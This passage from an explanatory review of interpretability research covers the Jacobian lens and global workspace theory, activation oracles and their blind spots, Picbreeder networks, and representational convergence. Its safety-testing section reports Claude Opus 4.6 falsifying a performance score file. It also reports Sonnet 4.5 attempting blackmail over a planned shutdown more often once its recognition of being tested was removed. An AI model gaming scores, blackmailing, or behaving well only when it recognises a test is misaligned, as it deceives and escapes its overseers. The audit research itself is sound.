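| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first (90 prompts) |
|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
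| Remainder, with the word's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in these directions but had most of the effect. This is partly because the lens selects directions for their influence on later output. That selection less obviously explains why replacing "spider" with "ant" produces the right number of legs for an ant.

A model can also use one representation to answer several kinds of question. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of swapping "France" for "China", which changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This example was more successful than average. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for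 countries and worst for numbers.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were barely affected. Performance on arithmetic problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

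Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if the same representations serve both report and silent reasoning, training a model in what it would say if asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. To test this, they trained Haiku 4.5 only on written reflections about ethical principles. In one test, an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report on its work. The training lowered the model's average dishonesty score on this test from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement and made the original model more deceptive, so the effect was less specific to the trained model.

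### The comparison with a global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with such a workspace because the model can report its contents, change them on request, reason with them and use them in different tasks, but does not need them for routine processing. They also found that the J-space has meaningful content mainly between 38% and 92% of the way through the network. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time. MLP layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Switching off 1%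 of the attention heads in that part of the network, chosen because they copied J-space content, cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

These are measurements of what the network does. Calling the result a workspace is an interpretation, and whether the network is conscious is a further question. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional resemblance to access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Anthropic likewise states that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

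When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions while Claude described its stream of consciousness, the descriptions became flat and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person opening an unexpected letter. The J-space apparently helps Claude write about anyone's experience, so the result is not evidence that Claude has experiences.

Anthropic invited several experts to respond and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern form of the theory, are the most favourable. They call the finding a landmark and think it meets their criterion of global availability. They also list large differences from people: the network has no self-sustaining activity, no body,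 and no lasting memory of its conversations.

Dehaene and Naccache's theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which they at first found no sign of. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the blend, but from 38% of the way through the network onward, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but a network without a shared workspace could also make a sharp choice between two words.

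Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, accept that some representations are unusually accessible but are not yet convinced that these form a single connected system. The lens would pick out any representations that promote later words, even if they reached the output by unrelated mechanisms, and the paper doesn't show the separate specialised modules that the traditional theory describes. They consider the work the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internals of language models, but remain highly uncertain whether such models have subjective experience.

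Neel Nanda replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but offers no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. For some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word, so the simpler explanation, that the two directions overlap, may hold in some cases. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space*, which Anthropic did not commission, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

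### Asking a second model about the activations

Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe activations in sentences, which can express plans and relations between concepts that a list of single words can't. Activation oracles are trained on a version of this task called LatentQA, answering open-ended questions about another model's activations.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes how an activation oracle works. The researchers run the model under study, called the subject, on some text and record its activation vector for each token at one layer. They put these vectors into reserved places in the oracle's prompt, next to an ordinary question such as what word the subject is hiding. The oracle is a copy of the subject with a small set of additional weights, which the researchers train on examples until the oracle answers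 them correctly.

The oracle's answers are hard to check when nobody knows the truth, so researchers build test models with a known secret. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it avoided saying. Cooperative copies gave hints, while strict copies refused to discuss the word. The two then asked the oracle for the word and recorded whether it gave that exact word or, as judged by Claude Sonnet, something close in meaning. They also recorded how probable the right word was among the oracle's possible answers, since that word can be likely even when the oracle answers with another.

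### A blind spot acquired in training

One might expect an oracle trained on a particular subject to become an expert on it. Bersia and Gaintseva found the reverse. These are the results for cooperative subjects whose additional training consisted only of the guessing game:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% | 99% |
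| A subject with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% |
| A subject with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on a subject with a different word lowers its exact accuracy by 23 points, so some of the loss does not depend on the words matching. When the words do match, accuracy falls by another 36 points. An oracle trained on the "leaf" subject thus became especially bad at reporting "leaf". With strict subjects, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller, but training on the matching word still gave no reliable advantage.

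Linear probes could still decode the word from the oracle's activations when the oracle did not report it. Logit-lens readings showed the word being suppressed on the way to the output, and removing the oracle's training changes from one range of layers at a time traced the failure to the middle and later layers. The oracle likely learns to ignore a signal that is present in every training example, because it doesn't help to distinguish one correct answer from another.

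Probes on the subjects' own activations were almost perfect, but they may not have decoded the word. Their training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned copies, so a probe could have succeeded by identifying which copy the activations came from. The oracle trained only on the original model could not have learned to identify the copies this way, so its success is better evidence that the word can be decoded from the subjects' activations.

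When an oracle doesn't report a concept, an auditor can't tell from that alone whether the subject model doesn't represent the concept or the oracle has learned not to report it. Comparing several oracles trained on different models would help, because in these experiments each oracle's blind spot depended on the word in its own training.

### Answers that sound right

An oracle could also work out the word from hints alone, because when a cooperative subject gives a hint, its activations contain that hint. Bersia and Gaintseva partly controlled for this with prompts that made the subject write uninformative text. The oracle trained on the original model still did well on cooperative subjects, so it was not relying only on hints. A guesser that sees only the text would be a more direct baseline, as it was for probes that read users' attributes from conversations.

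A language model can produce a plausible answer even if neither the activations nor the text contains one. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that describe activations in free text are more likely to invent content this way than methods that produce word lists. In a related experiment, they told Claude that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. Nobody had inserted anything, but the most likely next word was "elephant". When they did insert "lightning", Claude reported lightning. Its report therefore depended on its activations, but a confident report didn't prove that anyone had inserted a thought.

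Natural-language autoencoders have a built-in check on their descriptions. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the description is invented, the reconstruction should be poor. But the check applies to the description as a whole, so one false detail in a mostly accurate description might barely affect the reconstruction.

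### Use in safety testing

These readings are useful for safety because a model may recognise a test or consider deception without writing anything about it. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. Anthropic reports that "realistic" appeared in the readouts as the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The company takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended the data to look plausible. That may be right, but "manipulation" may not indicate deception, since "data manipulation" is also an ordinary term for changing data. The edit itself was already visible in the transcript.

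An intervention on Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence. In this test, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts before the model had written anything, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". After that, the model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

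The model's good behaviour thus depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing an equally influential set of unrelated words would help to rule out the possibility that the intervention disrupted its judgement more generally. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be useful in such audits mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and expects it to produce many false positives and miss some important things. Gurnee and colleagues add that a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, just as Claude continued a Spanish passage correctly after they replaced "Spanish" with "French" there.

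## Networks with the same outputs: whether they encode the same things

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture but compute it very differently. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The other was trained with gradient descent, the usual method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

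### Two networks that draw a skull

Each network generates a single picture. A program runs the network once for every pixel, giving it the pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and the network outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

Picbreeder showed a user 15 pictures at a time. The user chose favourites, and the site made new pictures by randomly changing the weights of the networks that had generated the favourites, sometimes adding units or connections. Users had no set goal and could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

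Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network as a stack of ordinary layers that performs the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colour at each of 65,536 pixels. The copy looks identical. (Gradient descent failed in all three attempts on the original, more sparsely connected architecture.)

Since the only input is a pixel's position, a hidden unit can be displayed as an image, like the output, by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there. The image is a complete record of what the unit does, which nobody could produce for a language model. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the unit images are distinct, because many units just pass a value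 on to the next layer. In the trained network, the unit images are irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the output.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. Pairs of networks for a butterfly and an apple differed in the same way. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem. The researchers chose which examples to print, but published the full set.

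Two networks can give the same outputs but encode different things. Suppose a pixel's brightness should be |x|, its distance from the vertical midline. Network A computes |x| with one unit. Network B uses two units, ReLU(x) for the right half and ReLU(−x) for the left. In both networks, each unit has an output weight of 1, so both give 0.5 at x = 0.5 and at x = −0.5. If we raise one of these weights to 1.5, network A gives 0.75 at both points, but network B gives 0.75 at one and 0.5 at the other.

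### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as network B does with distance from the midline. They call it entangled if properties that should be independent affect one another, as size and stem do in the trained apple. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. They expect such networks to generalise poorly where examples are scarce, to produce poor variations on what they have learned, and to have difficulty learning new things.

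A well-organised representation can look disordered when viewed along the wrong axes, as the rotated code for size and brightness did in the variational autoencoder. The researchers therefore redrew the layers of the network trained to produce the skull along their principal components, but the layers looked only slightly better organised. They also changed the weights along random directions, which favours no particular axes, and the trained network still produced meaningless distortions. Networks that used only ReLU units had the same problem.

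Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed goal matters more than the algorithm. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with the finished pictures as targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. The order in which features were discovered may also matter. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, so later features could build on the symmetry.

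However, the weight test favours the evolved networks, because Picbreeder made new pictures by changing weights. Users would have found little worth choosing if small changes ruined a network's pictures, so the process probably selected for networks that respond sensibly to such changes. Gradient descent applies no such selection. The difference between the networks is real, but part of it may be specific to breeding.

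*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with vision-language models instead of people choosing the pictures. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network had fairly smooth effects, and most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or the mouth. Breeding without people seems to produce some of the robustness but not the clean division into parts, though this evidence comes from only one skull, which is cruder. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to Picbreeder pictures, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

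### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as an analogy for a large model, with each pixel standing for one possible prompt and the whole picture for everything the model can do. They argue that fracture may be widespread in large models and that better performance does not guarantee its absence. They do not claim that all gradient descent leads to fracture or that they have proved it occurs in large models.

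Some of the evidence is behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but in three more trials it gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Perhaps these models had separate mechanisms for adding objects and adding animals, or for the two kinds of hand. But a model with a single mechanism for extra thumbs could also fail on apes because it draws ape hands badly.

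The researchers' own argument also implies that behaviour is weak evidence. GPT-4 adds the animals correctly, but they point out that it may have unified its arithmetic or may just have learned more separate cases. If errors support the hypothesis and correct answers don't weaken it, only evidence from inside the model can test it. They cite some, including the local rules in Othello-GPT and a study in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. These computations are piecemeal, but it is hard to know how much tidier they could be in such a network.

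The main problem with the analogy is that the skull network had to learn only one picture. Training rewarded it for the right colour at each pixel, which did not favour treating the two halves alike. Reusing mechanisms helps much more when a network learns from millions of pictures. Gradient descent also produced the GANs in which one latent direction turned many different heads and the same 20 units could add doors to many walls. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such latent spaces are surprisingly interpretable, but note that those studies varied inputs or activations, not weights.

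A more direct test would be to train one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and see whether symmetry appears in the hidden layers. The researchers leave this for future work. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines one expected problem, the loss of old abilities when a network learns new ones. It again takes its well-organised networks from Picbreeder, so it can't show how common fracture is in large models.

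### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are much more optimistic about scale in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and text, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them. Barez and colleagues list the idea among the core hypotheses of research on network internals.

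Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. By this reasoning, the skull is not a counterexample, because a network with one small task is under little pressure to adopt any particular representation.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With ideal training, the dot product of the vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

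PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they appear together 0.04/0.01 = 4 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event has exactly one image and one description, these probabilities are the same in pictures and in text, so both networks end up with the same dot products.

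As a partial check, the researchers compared which colours occur near each other in photographs with how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement of colours people perceive. But the derivation fails when a description loses information. For example, if captions use "animal" for both dogs and cats, a network trained on them can't recover separate values for the two. The shared model in this argument also consists only of co-occurrence statistics, like the ones from which Karkada and colleagues derived maps and calendars.

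### Counting shared neighbours

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each item i, they find its k nearest neighbours among the activations of each model, S(i) for the image model and T(i) for the language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours in common:

score = average over i of |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

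Suppose there are four captioned pictures, and the models rank the neighbours of each as follows:

| Item | Image model, nearest first | Language model, nearest first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, sheep, car | sheep, wolf, car |
| Wolf | dog, sheep, car | sheep, dog, car |
| Sheep | dog, wolf, car | dog, wolf, car |
| Car | sheep, dog, wolf | dog, sheep, wolf |

With k = 1, only the sheep has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.25. With k = 2, every item has the same two neighbours in both, so the score is 1. Neighbours chosen at random would score 0.33 on average for k = 1 and 0.67 for k = 2. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of items.

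Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with image models, but the score only reached 0.16, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would share about 0.1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

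In another experiment, more detailed captions increased alignment. This fits their view that two representations can agree only about information present in both inputs.

### Data, size and the choice of measure

The image models and language models mostly had no training files in common, but people photograph and write about many of the same things, so similar training data might explain some of the alignment. The training objective evidently matters too. CLIP, which trains on images paired with text, aligned better with language models than the other image models did, and its alignment fell after further training to classify images.

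Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Most of the models were fairly small, and many of these were trained on synthetic images, but others were much larger and trained on photographs. The most capable models may therefore also have been similar in size, design and training data. Since the researchers measured alignment on photographs, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of capability.

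Larger models can get higher alignment scores even if their representations are no more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that greater width and depth inflate the scores, and that taking the maximum over layers favours deeper models. A deeper model has more pairs of layers to compare, so it has more chances to get a high score. If the scores for different pairs varied independently around the same average, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Real layers are not independent, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still account for part of a rise in alignment with model size.

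The number of items matters as well. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased it from 1,024 to a million and found that the link between alignment and language performance weakened. It also corrected the score for chance:

(score − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, correcting for chance lowers 0.16 only to 0.15, so chance is not the explanation. A likelier one is that two models can agree about a picture's broad subject but disagree about the details, which matter more in a larger set. Among a thousand varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog may be other animals, whereas among a million they are very similar dogs.

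Poor captions may explain some of the weakening, because a caption that gives only a person's name describes little of the picture. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the link with performance returns when the captions are clean and informative enough. This supports a limited form of convergence, at least where text and image contain much of the same information.

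The trend also depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items, and Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with it, even between models of the same kind. They prefer to compare nearest neighbours because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, hardly matters. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from a shared model of reality to some agreement about which things are most alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance and similarity are linked only under the neighbour measure, and that alignment is higher for more frequent words.

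*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models using both CKA and the neighbour measure. By CKA, models of the same architectural family were more alike in their middle layers, and family predicted similarity better than developer or training data. The neighbour measure was inconclusive. A harder test for shared meaning between synonyms in disguised wording gave a robust result in only one of four models.

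### What a shared representation would be about

Even a high score would not settle what two networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose two models both place dogs near wolves. Both may represent a kind of animal, or both may respond to fur, or to fur and forests. The score is the same in each case, so it cannot show whether the models share an understanding or just a shortcut. Testing them on pictures of dogs indoors or of other furry animals would help tell these possibilities apart. The paper recommends a more active, task-based analysis.

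*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation, on the grounds that the probability distribution of events in the world isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection seems partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues do describe a set of vectors that would encode such statistics. The harder problem is that comparing two models with each other doesn't test whether either matches the world. The linear maps between Othello models have the same limitation.

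### Carrying a reading from one network to another

The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because the alignment score measures how a layer arranges its inputs, while fracture concerns how the weights compute that arrangement. At the output layer, the two skull networks would have an alignment score of 1, since their colours match at every pixel. Their earlier layers would probably differ. A layer that responds only to distance from the midline gives mirror-image pixels the same activations, which makes them nearest neighbours, but a patchwork need not place them together.

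For the same reason, behaviour alone cannot confirm an interpretation of what a network encodes. Both networks produce the symmetrical skull, but only one has a hidden unit for symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as two representations agreeing on everything observed but disagreeing once someone intervenes. Many internal mechanisms could likewise produce a language model's correct answers. The orbit model is a similar reason for caution, because it predicted positions well but extrapolated poorly to forces.

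If representations converge, a property found in one network is a good candidate to look for in the next, but it may be in a different layer. Schaerf argues against the Platonic hypothesis on the grounds that diffusion models have similar components in entirely different layers. Huh and colleagues' score would not detect this difference, because it uses the best-matching pair of layers wherever they are. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* finds that the representations of two generative language models are often most similar in later layers, while those of a generative model and a text-embedding model are similar mainly in early to intermediate layers.

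The labels of individual neurons also don't carry over automatically from one network to another. Rotating every activation vector changes what each neuron responds to, but it preserves all the dot products and therefore the nearest neighbours. This means two networks with a perfect similarity score can have quite different neurons. Lists of features from sparse autoencoders are even less stable, since they can differ between two runs on the same network.

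Asperti and Tonelli found linear maps between face generators. Where such a map exists, directions are easier to transfer from one network to another. One could fit the map on ordinary inputs, use it to transfer a direction for smiling or truth, and add that direction to the second network's activations. If the output changes as predicted, the interpretation of the direction also holds in the second network. An alignment score of 0.16 is too low to assume this without testing it.
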